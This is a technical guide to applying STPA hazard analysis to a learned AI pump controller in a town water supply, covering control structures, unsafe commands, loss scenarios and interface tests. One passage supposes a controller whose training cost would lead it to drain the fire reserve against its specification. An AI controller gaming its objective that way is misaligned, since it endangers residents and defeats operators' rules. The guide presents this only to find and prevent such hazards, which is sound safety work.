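STPA needs some adaptation for a learned controller, because its usual prompts come from conventional engineering. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) offers AI-specific prompts for each part of a control loop, including the controller's algorithm, its model of the process, the sensors and the delays. The paper demonstrates these prompts on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. It also mentions two other works from 2025, by Mylius and by Ayvali, that apply STPA to AI systems.

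The prompts cover a single, simple control loop during operation. Barrett and colleagues have not fully dealt with systems of several AI agents, AI that modifies its own training, or control that people and AI share. This limits the prompts' usefulness for infrastructure, where an AI controller often works alongside an operator and other controllers. One demonstration also can't show how many flaws the prompts help a team find. A reviewer can still use the prompts as extra questions. For the example network, a reviewer might ask what the AI controller learned to do when readings arrive late, if its training data contained only punctual ones.

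Language models could do some of the writing, since much of an analysis consists of long lists of commands and circumstances. Before relying on one, a team should measure its errors on a part of the plant that the team has already analysed by hand. Suppose the team found 40 scenarios for the pump command. The model lists 55, of which 30 match the team's, 10 are real scenarios the team hadn't found, and 15 are impossible in this plant. The model missed 10 of the 50 scenarios now known, or 20%, and 15 of its 55 entries, or 27%, were wrong. The missed scenarios matter more, because a team that had started from the model's list might never have looked for them, whereas the impossible entries only waste time. Deciding which scenarios the plant can tolerate is a safety decision, which CISA advises against leaving to a language model.

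### Objections to STPA

Hundreds of scenarios are too many for a utility with three engineers, but the older methods can be worse. Ray Torok of EPRI told the NRC hearing that an FMEA might run to 1,000 pages, much of it about failures that don't affect safety. He guessed that working from the top down first might reduce it to 100 pages.

A team still has to decide what to fix first. Klein's group at Google considers how many ways a scenario can come about and, above all, how much it would cost to prevent. Snover admits that this departs from the MIT approach, which requires a nuclear plant's designers to solve every scenario. A water utility shouldn't copy Google completely, because the cheapest repairs may leave the most dangerous scenario in place. It can first require repairs for every scenario that could injure someone or cut off the supply, then rank the rest by cost.

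STPA also produces no probabilities, which frustrates managers who have to compare one risk with another. Klein replies that accurate probabilities need a great many samples. Teikari recounts a related criticism from Fleming and colleagues, that a fault-tree analysis of US air traffic control gave human errors probabilities that nobody could verify. This is a good argument against inventing numbers, but a utility should use sound data where it has them, such as 20 years of pump-failure records. *Risk Informed Design* (Gibson, 2022) explains that EPRI now uses STPA to find hazards and their causes within a wider risk-assessment procedure. The NRC staff in Thomas's trial likewise saw STPA and probabilistic analysis as complementary.

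The objection that results depend on the analyst is harder to answer. After the trial, NRC staff said they had no criteria for judging the competence of STPA analysts or evaluating their results. In NRC's *Hazard Analysis for Nuclear Automation* (2022), the moderator of a later panel reported that international workshops had found the same difficulty in evaluating hazard analyses of digital safety systems generally. The objection also applies to FMEA, which Teikari calls highly subjective.

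Larger teams help. In the NRC trial, groups of about four or more produced the most consistent results. A utility can also have two groups analyse the same loop separately and use the overlap to estimate what both missed. If one group finds 20 scenarios, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists, then together they have found 23. The second group found 12 of the first group's 20, or 60%. If it found the same share of all the scenarios there are, the total is

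15 / 0.6 = 25

so about two remain. This is probably too optimistic, since people with the same training tend to overlook the same things.

STPA is also hard to teach. All the participants who answered the survey at the end of the NRC seminars said they had understood the topics, but understanding a seminar is easier than running an analysis, and Thomas contrasts these sessions with an 80-hour training class. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus reports that a three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of those registered came. Most of those who attended never tried the method on their own systems. Google has since turned to short recordings with homework.

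A utility can avoid much of this by hiring one experienced facilitator for its first review and having one of its own engineers work alongside the facilitator. The other team members mainly need to know the plant. HAZOP teams already work this way, with a single experienced leader.

### Choosing and combining the methods

The choice depends on the depth of the review, the skills at hand and whether someone needs a number.

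| Situation | Method | In the example town |
|---|---|---|
| Short review | Checklist and what-if analysis | Pump-wear forecast |
| Full review | STPA, with a facilitator and at least four people | AI controller, together with the forecast, gateway, alarm and operator |
| Full review, but no STPA facilitator available | HAZOP, with guidewords applied to readings and commands as well as to water | The same |
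| Safety depends on a particular device | FMEA of that device | The tank's float switch |
| A decision depends on how often something fails, and good records exist | Fault tree | Whether to buy a third pump |

In a full review, STPA or HAZOP should come first. It shows which devices need an FMEA and which events need a fault tree, so the team doesn't have to analyse every relay. If the plant already has a HAZOP from before the AI was installed, the team should keep it and add the new readings and commands, because the old study still covers the pipes and pumps.

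The chair can test the team the way the NRC tested its staff. The chair picks an old incident from this plant or a similar one, describes the system as it was the day before without saying what happened, and asks the team to analyse it. If the team misses the real cause, it needs a better facilitator or different members before it starts on the AI controller.

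## Mapping the control structure and finding unsafe commands

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide STPA into four steps, and a review team follows them here for the town's water supply.

### Step 1: losses, hazards and constraints

A loss is an outcome that somebody with a stake in the system can't accept. The fire brigade, the residents and the water company might name three: no water for firefighting, contaminated drinking water, and a burst main that floods a street.

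The company can't control everything that leads to a loss, such as when a house catches fire. STPA therefore works with hazards, which are states of the system that the company can control and that lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. A tank holding only 700 m³ is a hazard. If nothing burns that night, the town suffers no loss and the operator can refill the tank.

| Loss | Hazard | Constraint |
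|---|---|---|
| No water for firefighting | Low tank: the tank holds less than 900 m³ | The tank must hold at least 900 m³ |
| Contaminated drinking water | Low pressure: the mains are at lower pressure than the wet ground around them, so dirty water can seep in through leaks | The mains must stay at higher pressure than the ground around them |
| Burst main | High pressure: the mains are at a higher pressure than the pipes can bear | The mains must stay below the pipes' rated pressure |

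Each of these constraints restates a hazard as a requirement to prevent it. The team also needs constraints for when a hazard occurs anyway. Nolan (2020), in *Constraints and Controls*, gives an example of each kind for a public water supply: the water must meet quality standards, and if it doesn't, someone must reduce the public's exposure, for example by telling people to boil it. For the tank, the team might write that if the volume falls below 900 m³, the operator must find out within five minutes and run the pumps at full flow. The town already fails to meet this constraint because its low-level alarm relies on the gateway.

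"The level sensor sticks" doesn't belong in the table, because it is only one possible cause of a low tank. A team that lists it as a hazard will look for stuck sensors and may miss other ways the tank could empty. Leveson and Thomas also advise listing at most seven to ten hazards and leaving out the word "unsafe", because "unsafe water level" doesn't specify which level to prevent.

### Step 2: the control structure

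The control structure is a diagram of who or what commands each process and what feedback each controller receives. The controllers with the most authority go at the top, with arrows pointing down for commands and up for feedback. The table here gives the same information in rows. Its last column is the process model, which is what a human or machine controller takes to be the current state of the process.

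| Controller | Commands | Feedback | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water company | Sets operating rules, including the 1,200 m³ limit; approves new versions of the model | Monthly electricity costs; incident reports | The AI controller saves money and the tank stays above its reserve |
| Vendor | Installs new versions of the model | Logs of forecast and actual demand | The town uses water as it did in the training data |
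| Operator | Sets pump flow by hand; switches the AI controller on or off | Reported volume; the last setpoint sent; low-level alarm; phone calls | How full the tank is, how much the pumps deliver, and who is in control |
| AI controller | Sends a pump-flow setpoint every 15 minutes | Reported volume | How full the tank is and how much water the town is about to use |
| Local controller | Sets the speed of the pump motors | Measured flow | The current flow and the setpoint that applies |
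| Float switch | Cuts power to the pumps | Water height at the top of the tank | Whether the tank is about to overflow |

The pumps, the tank and the mains go at the bottom of the diagram, as the processes under control.

The AI controller also receives the electricity price and the demand forecast, which go on the diagram as sideways arrows. The price strongly influences the pumps, but it isn't a command because the power company isn't trying to control the tank. Leveson and Thomas define a controller by its purpose, as something that makes decisions to reach a goal and usually watches whether they work. Beginners worry about these distinctions more than they need to, because a team that mislabels a command as feedback will normally find the same problem in step 4, when it asks what happens if that feedback goes missing.

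To find missing feedback, the team works out what information each controller needs to carry out its responsibilities, then checks whether anything supplies it. Leveson and Thomas demonstrate this on aircraft brakes. A brake controller that has to pulse the brakes in a skid must detect the skid, so it needs the wheel speeds. In the town, the team finds four gaps this way.

| Responsibility | What the controller needs to know | What it gets |
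|---|---|---|
| The operator steps in if the AI controller drains the tank | The volume now | A volume of unknown age |
| The operator checks that the pumps follow commands | The actual flow | Only the setpoint last sent |
| The AI controller keeps water for firefighting | Whether firefighters are using the hydrants | Nothing, because the fire brigade phones the operator |
| The vendor retrains the model when the town changes | New large users of water | Nothing, because the company has no procedure for telling the vendor about the new brewery |

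The map also shows where two controllers have authority over one device. For each device, the team lists everything that can command it. If the list has more than one entry, the team asks which command takes precedence, whether each controller is notified of the other's commands, and how long a command stays in effect.

The local controller and the float switch both control the pumps, and the float switch overrides the local controller because it cuts the power. The pump-flow setpoint can come from the AI controller or the operator. The control engineer reads the local controller's program and finds that it follows whichever setpoint arrived last, so a flow that the operator sets by hand lasts at most 15 minutes before the AI controller replaces it.

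The operator's off switch needs the same check, because the vendor's installation program may restart the AI controller after an update. Reddit had a similar problem with ordinary automation in August 2016. As Nolan describes it, staff switched off their autoscaler, a program that adds and removes servers, because they were doing maintenance on a system that supplied its data. A configuration management program switched the autoscaler back on, and it took the site down.

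### Step 3: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in some context because a controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for too long or too short a time. The team examines one command at a time. This table covers the AI controller's "reduce pump flow" command.

| Type | The AI controller… | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | does not reduce the flow when a repair crew has partly closed the main to the tank | High pressure |
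| Not given | does not reduce the flow when the tank is nearly full | Low pressure and high pressure |
| Given | reduces the flow below demand when the tank holds less than 1,100 m³ | Low tank |
| Given | reduces the flow while firefighters are drawing water | Low tank |
| Given | reduces the flow to zero in one step when the pumps are at full speed | Low pressure and high pressure |
| Wrong time or order | reduces the flow more than a minute after a crew starts to close the main | High pressure |
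| Wrong time or order | reduces the flow after the operator has raised it for an emergency | Low tank |
| Wrong duration | keeps the flow below demand after the tank has fallen to 1,100 m³ | Low tank |
| Wrong duration | ends the reduction before the crew has reopened the main | High pressure |

The figure of 1,100 m³ comes from the worst quarter of an hour, with demand at its peak and the pumps off:

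900 + 800 × 0.25 = 1,100 m³

The company's limit of 1,200 m³ leaves a margin of 100 m³ above that.

The nearly full tank belongs in the analysis even though the float switch prevents an overflow, because the switch can create a different hazard when it works. Suppose the tank contains 2,900 m³ at night, 100 m³ short of full, with demand at 200 m³ an hour and the pumps delivering 1,000. The tank gains 800 m³ an hour and is full in seven and a half minutes, before the next setpoint is due. The float switch then cuts the power while the pumps are at full speed, and the sudden stop sends a pressure wave along the main. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to list unsafe control actions even where a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail or be inadequate.

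The one-minute entry also means that protection against high pressure has to sit in the local controller. An AI controller that acts every 15 minutes can't respond within a minute, however well its developers train it.

Every entry describes the actual state of the plant. "Reduces the flow when its data shows a full tank" would be a mistake because it gives a cause instead of the context, which steers the team away from other causes. "Reduces the flow, causing a shortage" would also be a mistake because it gives the result instead of the context, so the team can't tell when the controller must not reduce the flow.

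Leveson and Thomas say the four types of unsafe command are provably complete. For a command that carries a number, the "given" type also covers too much, too little and the wrong direction, which is why the table includes the sudden drop to zero. The duration type applies only to commands that stay in force, such as setpoints.

Each entry translates directly into a rule for the controller, such as "must not reduce the flow while firefighters are drawing water". The operator's and the vendor's commands have their own tables. For example, the vendor's command "install a new version" is unsafe during the evening peak if the restart leaves the pumps on an old setpoint. Failing to install a new version after the brewery opens can also cause harm.

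### Step 4: loss scenarios

A loss scenario is a causal account of how an unsafe control action could arise, or how a safe command could fail to take effect. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, gives teams four places to start with each unsafe control action:

- The controller has correct information about the situation and still acts unsafely.
- The controller's information doesn't show the true situation.
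- The controller acts correctly, but the process receives something else.
- The process receives the right command and doesn't respond properly.

For each unsafe command, the team asks whether a fault could cause it, and then whether it could happen with every part working as specified. The second question covers late and frozen readings, but the three scenarios developed here have other causes.

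### A fire that looks like a sensor fault

Here the AI controller's process model is wrong, although every reading it receives is correct. The unsafe control action is reducing the flow while firefighters are drawing water.

Level sensors sometimes send false readings, so the developers added a filter. At peak demand with the pumps off, the tank loses at most 200 m³ in 15 minutes. The filter therefore rejects any reading more than 200 m³ below the previous figure and substitutes an estimate based on the demand forecast.

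At 18:00 the tank holds 2,000 m³, the town is using 800 m³ an hour, and the AI controller has reduced the pumps to 300 m³ an hour because electricity is expensive. Firefighters then start drawing another 500 m³ an hour. The tank now loses 250 m³ every quarter of an hour, but the filter rejects every reading, so the estimate falls by only (800 − 300) × 0.25 = 125 m³ in that time.

| Time | Water in the tank | AI controller's figure |
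|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 2,000 m³ | 2,000 m³ |
| 18:15 | 1,750 m³ | 1,875 m³ |
| 18:30 | 1,500 m³ | 1,750 m³ |
| 19:00 | 1,000 m³ | 1,500 m³ |
| 19:45 | 250 m³ | 1,125 m³ |

The AI controller's figure does not drop below 1,200 m³ until 19:45, when the controller raises the flow. Without the filter, it would have raised the flow at 19:00, and the tank would have held 775 m³ at 19:45. The operator might notice the true level and step in sooner, but STPA is a worst-case method, so the scenario stays on the list.

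The requirement is that the AI controller must not replace two readings in a row with its own estimate. When it rejects a second reading in a row, it must alert the operator and hand over to the fallback controller, which is conventional automation. In this town, the fallback controller pumps at full flow until the sensor reads 2,500 m³. If the sensor really is faulty and reads low, this could fill the tank up to the float switch, so the operator needs the alert.

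The test starts with a simulated tank holding 2,000 m³, the pumps delivering 300 m³ an hour, and demand at 1,300 m³ an hour. The pumps must reach full flow within half an hour. A second run uses normal demand and a single false reading of 500 m³. The flow must not change in this run, because the filter must still reject a single false reading.

### A command that the pumps ignore

In the second case the AI controller gives the right command but nothing happens. The effect is the same as if it had kept the flow reduced for too long.

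At 16:30 a technician puts the local controller into maintenance mode to check a pump. In this mode the controller acknowledges new setpoints but doesn't act on them, so that nobody can change the motor speed while someone is working on the pump. The technician leaves at 17:00 without switching the mode back. The tank holds 2,000 m³, demand is 800 m³ an hour and the pumps are delivering 300. This matches the rate the AI controller is requesting, so nobody notices that the local controller is still in maintenance mode.

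At 18:45 the tank is down to 1,125 m³. The AI controller sends a setpoint of 1,000, receives an acknowledgement, and sends the same setpoint again at 19:00. The operator's screen shows "1,000", but the pumps are still delivering 300. The tank reaches the fire reserve at 19:12.

According to Leveson and Thomas, a common flaw is that a controller assumes its earlier commands worked, especially when no feedback would show otherwise. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) traces the road-closure problem in Google Maps to the same assumption. Rejecting a command can also be a sensible feature. In a training exercise from *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), an engineer orders a faulty online service back to its previous version. The service rejects the command because someone has repaired it by hand, and it is built not to overwrite emergency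 repairs.

The local controller must report its mode and the measured flow. If the flow differs from the latest setpoint by more than 50 m³ an hour for two minutes, an alarm must sound and indicate to the operator which mode the local controller is in.

The test is to put the local controller into maintenance mode, send it a setpoint of 1,000 and time the alarm. This requires the real controller, because a simulation may omit maintenance mode.

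### An override that lasts ten minutes

The last scenario starts from an unsafe control action by the operator, who doesn't raise the flow again after the AI controller has lowered it during a fire.

The fire brigade phones at 18:05, when the tank holds 1,800 m³. The operator sets the pumps to 1,000 by hand and turns to the next call. Under the old automation, which the operator relied on for ten years, a manual setting held until the operator released it. Nobody has told the operator that the new arrangement is different. At 18:15 the AI controller, which can't detect the fire, sends 300, and the local controller follows the newer command. The screen now shows 300 instead of 1,000 and doesn't indicate who changed it.

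The town and the firefighters together use 1,300 m³ an hour. At 18:15 the tank holds 1,750 m³. By 19:00 the operator expects

1,750 − (1,300 − 1,000) × 0.75 = 1,525 m³

but the tank actually holds

1,750 − (1,300 − 300) × 0.75 = 1,000 m³

The missing 525 m³ would have supplied the fire crew for about an hour.

A manual setpoint must stay in force until the operator releases it, and the screen must show who set the current flow. This requirement creates a smaller risk, since an operator may forget a manual setting of 1,000 and overfill the tank overnight. An hourly reminder would remove most of that risk.

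In this test, a reviewer asks an operator who hasn't heard about the scenario to raise the flow by hand in a simulated emergency. The reviewer keeps the operator busy with phone calls for half an hour, then asks how much the pumps are delivering and who set the flow. The answers must match the simulator.

### What changes when the controller is learned

In the fire scenario, the team could find the filter by reading the program. But if the developers had deleted every rapid fall from the training data instead of using a filter, the trained model could respond to a fire just as badly, and there would be no line of code to find.

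Leveson and Thomas point out that the tuning constants of a conventional controller represent assumptions about how the process responds. An engineer can check three constants against the plant. A learned controller's weights also reflect assumptions about the tank and the town, but nobody can read them off. The reviewer therefore has to work backwards from an unsafe command, such as reducing the flow while firefighters are drawing water, and ask which inputs, training conditions and objective could produce it.

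*Inputs.* The AI controller receives the volume, the hour, the electricity price and the forecast, none of which directly indicates a fire. If a small fire and a busy evening produce the same inputs, a controller that calculates its setpoint from those inputs will choose the same setpoint for both, however much training it has had. The remedy is a new input, such as a button the operator presses to report a fire. A large fire changes the volume noticeably within a reading or two, so for large fires the next thing to check is the training.

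Two years of training records, with one setpoint every 15 minutes, contain 70,080 setpoints. If the town had two fires of three hours each, only 24 setpoints (0.03%) came during a fire. The controller could handle all 24 badly and its average results would hardly change. The reviewer asks the vendor how many setpoints in the training data came during fires and whether anyone removed them as outliers.

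*Objective.* Developers often train a controller to minimise a cost, with penalties for things it should avoid. Suppose moving 500 m³ of pumping out of the expensive hours saves €40, and the training penalty is €30 for each quarter of an hour below the fire reserve. A controller that learned this objective perfectly would draw on the reserve whenever a single quarter of an hour below it was enough to get the full saving, even if the specification prohibited this. A larger penalty would help, but a fixed limit in the local controller is safer because it doesn't depend on training.

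Thomas's prompts include the possibility that a controller develops or changes its own responsibilities. For a learned controller, the reviewer should compare the responsibilities the company assigned with those the training objective rewarded.

The answers to these questions are guesses about the controller's behaviour, which the team can test by experiment. The team fixes the price, hour and forecast, lowers the volume from 1,500 to 900 m³ in steps of 50, and records the volume at which the controller starts to pump more than the town uses. Then it repeats the 13 runs with the volume falling as fast as it would in a fire. When the vendor installs a new version, the team keeps the same questions and repeats the runs.

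### Mistakes that hide weaknesses

The network diagram that most plants already have can't serve as the control structure, though using it would save a day's work. It shows the control-room computers, the gateway and the radio link, but not that the operator can overrule the AI controller or that the vendor can replace the model, because that authority isn't tied to a particular cable. Labels such as "radio link" and "shared bus" mean the team has drawn a network diagram. A control structure has labels such as "tank volume" and "pump-flow setpoint". The network diagram becomes useful in step 4, when the team asks how the tank volume reaches the AI controller and finds that it passes through the gateway.

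Teams also leave out people and outside companies. Nolan argues that everyone who develops, operates and oversees a system is part of its control system, and that for nuclear reactors this includes governments and courts. A town's map doesn't need to include the courts, but without the vendor on it, the team would have missed the brewery and would not have noticed that news of a fire reaches the operator and goes no further. In an example from Klein and colleagues, two teams share responsibility for responding to alerts about a faulty service. The engineer who sees the errors does nothing, believing that a developer from the other team is on duty.

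Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake in step 4 is to list single causes, such as "sensor failure" or "loss of power", without a scenario around them. Such a list amounts to an FMEA and misses combinations. It can also miss what happened to the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft with conventional software. The lander's legs shook as they unfolded, their sensors registered the vibration as a landing, and the computer shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground. Thomas reports that the sensors and the computer both behaved as specified. The safety assessment had relied on methods that look for failures, and it overlooked a missing requirement that the engines keep running unless the sensors are indicating a landing at that moment.

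### When the map is complete enough

If the design is unfinished, a team can begin with one controller, one command and one process, and add the rest as designers make decisions. For an existing plant, Leveson and Thomas see no reason to leave out anything important that people know about.

A month of control-room logs is a good check on the map, because every logged action should match a command on it. The town's map fails because its table has no rows for the technician who changes the local controller's mode or the repair crew that closes a main, though both appear in the town's scenarios. The team adds both, lists their commands and feedback, and finds that the crew has no way to tell the AI controller about a closed valve. Gaps like this are normal on a first attempt, and the team should expect to return to step 2 several times.

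The team then checks that every responsibility has the commands and feedback it needs, or a written note of what is missing. Applying Thomas's four starting points for scenarios to the nine unsafe control actions in the table gives 36 headings. Under each, the team should have either a scenario or a reason why none is possible. Thomas acknowledges that the extra structure takes longer to teach. He and his colleagues spent 26 engineer-hours on one Google design, which would be less than a day each for a team of four. A water network with old equipment and several shifts of operators will probably take longer.

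The team can stop asking why once it has a requirement that works regardless of the underlying cause. For example, the flow alarm catches a local controller left in maintenance mode whether the technician forgot to switch it back, had to leave for another job, or thought a colleague would do it.

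## Checking the interfaces

The control structure shows what passes between the parts of the plant. The review team now checks each connection, because the devices at its two ends often come from different suppliers, and each supplier may have tested only its own device. The team takes the connections one at a time and asks ten questions about each.

| Check | Question | Evidence to demand | Sign of failure |
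|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning and units | Do both ends agree on what the number measures, in what unit and from what zero point? | A written definition and a hand measurement at two levels | The two ends use different names or ranges for the value |
| Age and quality | Can the receiver tell how old a reading is, and whether the sensor has reported a fault? | A raw message containing the time of measurement and a quality flag | The only time in the message is when it arrived |
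| Missing, frozen or out-of-range readings | What does the receiver do with each kind? | A demonstration with each kind | It keeps using the last good value |
| Timing and delay | How late can a reading or command arrive before it does harm? | Delays measured on a busy day, including the longest | The supplier quotes only an average |
| Competing commands | Which controller wins when two disagree, and for how long? | Two conflicting commands sent on purpose | The latest command always wins |
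| Operating modes | What does each side do in every mode of the other? | A list of all the combinations, with no blanks | A device acknowledges commands that it ignores |
| Start, stop and restart | What happens in the first minutes after power or communication returns? | A restart of one side while the other keeps running | Old commands take effect |
| Return to the fallback controller | Does the handover work if the AI goes silent? | A test in which someone unplugs the AI's network cable | The handover waits for a message from the AI |
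| Safety interlock | Can the AI, or anything it shares with the interlock, stop the interlock from working? | A wiring diagram and a trip test with the AI disconnected | Someone on the AI's network can bypass the interlock |
| Network paths | What new connections does the AI need, and who can open them? | Firewall rules and a recording of the actual traffic | A vendor's connection is always open |

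A quality flag is a marker sent with a reading to show whether it is good, doubtful or bad.

Ten questions for each of about 20 arrows makes 200 questions, but many take one line to answer. The team should start with the connections that carry the tank volume and the pump-flow setpoint. It should prefer a demonstration to a document, since a manual may describe an older version of the system. On a working plant, the team can run the disruptive tests on spare equipment, or at a quiet hour with an operator controlling the pumps by hand.

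### What a reading means and how old it is

Suppose the town's tank also holds 300 m³ below its outlet pipe, where the pumps can't use it. The old level sensor measured only usable water. A technician fits a new one that measures all the water, so 2,100 m³ of usable water now appears as 2,400. Both figures are plausible and in cubic metres. But when the AI controller draws the tank down until the reading reaches its 1,200 m³ limit, only 900 m³ of usable water is left, with no margin above the fire reserve.

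A written definition would be "usable volume above the outlet". The team then measures by hand to check whether the sensor reports that volume. They need to measure at two levels because a sensor with the wrong scale can still be right at one.

A time stamp shows a reading's age only if the clocks agree. If a sensor's clock runs ten minutes fast, old readings look new. Some older equipment has no room for a time stamp in its messages. A counter that goes up by one with each new measurement is often enough, and it doesn't need a clock. If the counter stops rising, the receiver is getting repeats. The sensor must add the counter, because one added by the gateway would keep rising while the gateway repeated an old reading.

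### A sensor that sticks at 2,100 m³

At 17:00 the level sensor jams at 2,100 m³. The AI controller has just stopped the pumps to wait for cheaper power, and demand is 800 m³ an hour. The water above the fire reserve lasts

(2,100 − 900) / 800 = 1.5 hours

so the tank reaches its reserve at 18:30. If nobody steps in, it is empty shortly before 19:40. The jam is a component fault, but the rules at the interface determine how much water the town loses.

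| Rule | When it acts | Water in the tank then |
|---|---|---|
| Reject readings outside 0 to 3,000 m³ | Never | |
| Reject readings more than five minutes old | Never | |
| Sound a low-level alarm based on the same sensor | Never | |
| Compare the change in the reading with the flow in and out | 17:15 | 1,900 m³ |
| Alert if the reading hasn't changed for 30 minutes | 17:30 | 1,700 m³ |
| Sound an alarm from a separate switch at 1,200 m³ | About 18:08 | 1,200 m³ |

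The age limit would have caught the frozen gateway, because the gateway was sending old readings. It misses the jammed sensor, which sends a new reading every time but with the same wrong number, so a plant also needs a rule that catches this second kind of fault.

The comparison with flow is the fastest. With the pumps off, the volume should have changed by

(0 − 800) × 0.25 = −200 m³

by 17:15, and the reading hasn't moved. The demand figure can come from a flow meter at the tank's outlet or from the forecast. Forecasts are never exact, so the rule needs some tolerance. A forecast that is 10% out at peak demand produces a gap of 80 m³ in an hour, and the company might set the alert at a gap of 150 m³ within the past hour.

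The 30-minute rule is simpler but gives false alarms. For example, if the town is using 200 m³ an hour at three in the morning and the pumps are delivering the same amount, the reading should stay constant.

The comparison also misses losses of less than 150 m³ an hour, because the gap never gets large enough. From just above 1,200 m³, a loss that slow would drain the tank to the fire reserve in about two hours, so the operator should compare the reading with a separate pressure gauge at the foot of the tank at least every two hours.

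When the rule acts at 17:15, it must alert the operator and hand over to the fallback controller. But the fallback controller would keep pumping at full flow, because the jammed sensor's reading never reaches 2,500 m³. Once demand drops to 200 m³ an hour, the remaining 1,100 m³ below the float switch could fill in under an hour and a half. The alert must therefore include an instruction to control the tank by hand using the pressure gauge, and the company must know how long operators need to do that (the takeover time).

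A gap in the other direction, where the reading falls faster than expected, may mean a fire or a burst main. The filter in the fire scenario treated such a reading as false, and the rule must not do the same.

### How solar plants misread the grid

In August 2016, solar inverters in California made a similar mistake. They responded correctly to a wrong reading, which disconnected a large amount of solar power. Inverters turn the direct current from solar panels into alternating current in step with the grid. These ones followed fixed settings and did not use AI. The figures come from NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017).

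On 16 August the Blue Cut fire spread towards a group of high-voltage lines in the Cajon Pass and caused 15 short circuits by the end of the day. The most damaging came at 11:45. Protective equipment cleared it normally in about 42 milliseconds, and the short circuit didn't cut any solar plants off from the grid. Yet the plants' output fell by 1,178 MW because their inverters reacted in three ways.

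Inverters supplying about 700 MW disconnected because they miscalculated the grid's frequency. The grid runs at 60 cycles a second (60 Hz), and an inverter calculates the frequency from the shape of the voltage wave. The short circuit distorted the wave, so some inverters calculated a frequency below 57 Hz, although the true frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. They were set to disconnect within 10 milliseconds at 57 Hz or less. A cycle lasts about 17 milliseconds, so they could disconnect after measuring less than one full cycle. By default, they then stayed off for about five minutes.

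Inverters supplying about 450 MW stopped delivering current because the voltage fell below 90% of normal. They stayed connected, but took about two minutes to return to their earlier output. Some manufacturers called this "riding through" a fault, while grid engineers used the phrase to mean that a plant keeps delivering power.

About another 100 MW disconnected to protect the inverters from excess current, and the manufacturers had not found the cause when NERC published its report.

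The grid's frequency recovered in about seven minutes. But the utility and California's grid operator then found that such losses had happened more than once. NERC lists eleven by May 2017.

The 57 Hz setting came from a misunderstanding of a table in NERC's standard. The table listed "instantaneous trip" at that frequency to show that a plant was allowed to disconnect, but manufacturers thought it was required to. Many inverters also had default settings from a different standard, written for small generators on local networks, and these settings conflicted with what the high-voltage grid needed.

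A review of the settings before connection would have had to ask:

- Over how many milliseconds does the inverter measure frequency, and what does it calculate when the wave is distorted?
- Does the rule behind each setting require a disconnection, or only allow it?
- What does the plant do when the voltage dips, and how soon is it back at full output?
- What does the inverter do when someone feeds it a recording of a real fault?

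The last question is the most useful because it doesn't depend on anyone having read the standard correctly. After the event, manufacturers played recordings from nearby substations into their inverters, and one model calculated the same false frequency. Its manufacturer and the grid operator agreed to make it wait five seconds before disconnecting for low frequency, about 120 times as long as the fault had lasted. Routine monitoring was a poor substitute for this test because the utility's system sampled only about every four seconds and could miss a short pause.

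Correcting settings after the event is slow. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) counts 26 solar developments and ten inverter manufacturers among those affected. One manufacturer said that about 40% of its installed inverters would need major changes or replacement to stop pausing at low voltage. A later NERC report describes another widespread loss of solar power, in Utah in April 2023. Testing with recordings matters even more for a learned controller, which may have no settings to read.

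### Modes, restarts and old commands

The town's local controller has three modes: automatic, manual and maintenance. The AI controller can be in control, only showing recommendations, or off. That makes nine combinations. For each one, the team records who or what sets the pump flow and what the operator's screen shows.

One combination of modes is undefined. If a technician puts the local controller into manual mode while the AI controller is on, the AI controller keeps sending setpoints. When the technician switches back to automatic two hours later, the local controller might apply the newest setpoint or the one it stored two hours earlier.

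The same question applies to restarts. Suppose the connection between the two controllers fails for 45 minutes and the network stores the commands. When the connection returns, setpoints of 300, 0 and 640 m³ an hour reach the pumps within a few seconds. Each was reasonable when the AI controller sent it, but together they make the pumps slow down, stop and start again, which can send pressure waves along the main. An expiry time prevents this. The local controller ignores any setpoint that is more than a minute old when it arrives, and hands over to the fallback controller if no new one arrives within 20 minutes.

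Commands should also state the desired result, not the change needed to reach it. If the AI controller sends "add 200 to the flow" and repeats the command because the acknowledgement was lost, the flow goes up by 400. Repeating "pump at 640" has no further effect. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* warns of the same problem when AI agents blindly retry unfinished tasks after an outage. Its example is a duplicate purchase, and the Microsoft outage it discusses had nothing to do with AI.

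Retries can also overload a network. This happened with ordinary network equipment on 13 November 2026, when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country for nearly five hours. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had overwhelmed older equipment. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) reports that the attempts began soon after technicians switched on a new router in Arkansas, and that air traffic controllers at 17 of 22 regional centres had intermittent radar and communications on both primary and backup lines.

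The companies disagree about the cause. Burke (2026) reports in *L3Harris Technologies* that the contractor running the network blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which years of testing had not revealed. The supplier, HPE, replied that its device performed "exactly as it was configured and did not fail". Both companies have a commercial interest in their version. Even so, a reviewer can learn from the case to ask how often a new device retries when it gets no answer, and how many attempts the oldest equipment on the network can handle.

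Some AI tools can order a restart themselves. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an intrusion-response agent that learned from 14 days of network traffic and uses six packet counts to decide whether to reboot a live process. Packet counts don't show whether a pump is running at full speed, so a reviewer would ask what prevents a reboot while one is.

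### The fallback controller and the interlock

The handover to the fallback controller has to work when the AI server has crashed, so the local controller must start the handover. In the simplest arrangement, the AI controller regularly sends a "still running" message, and the local controller switches over if several are missing. The program that calculates the setpoints should send this message, because otherwise the server could keep sending it while its forecasting program hangs.

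If the fallback controller takes over while the pumps are off, it should bring them up to full flow gradually. Control should return to the AI only with an operator's consent. Otherwise, the two controllers may keep switching back and forth whenever a reading is close to a limit.

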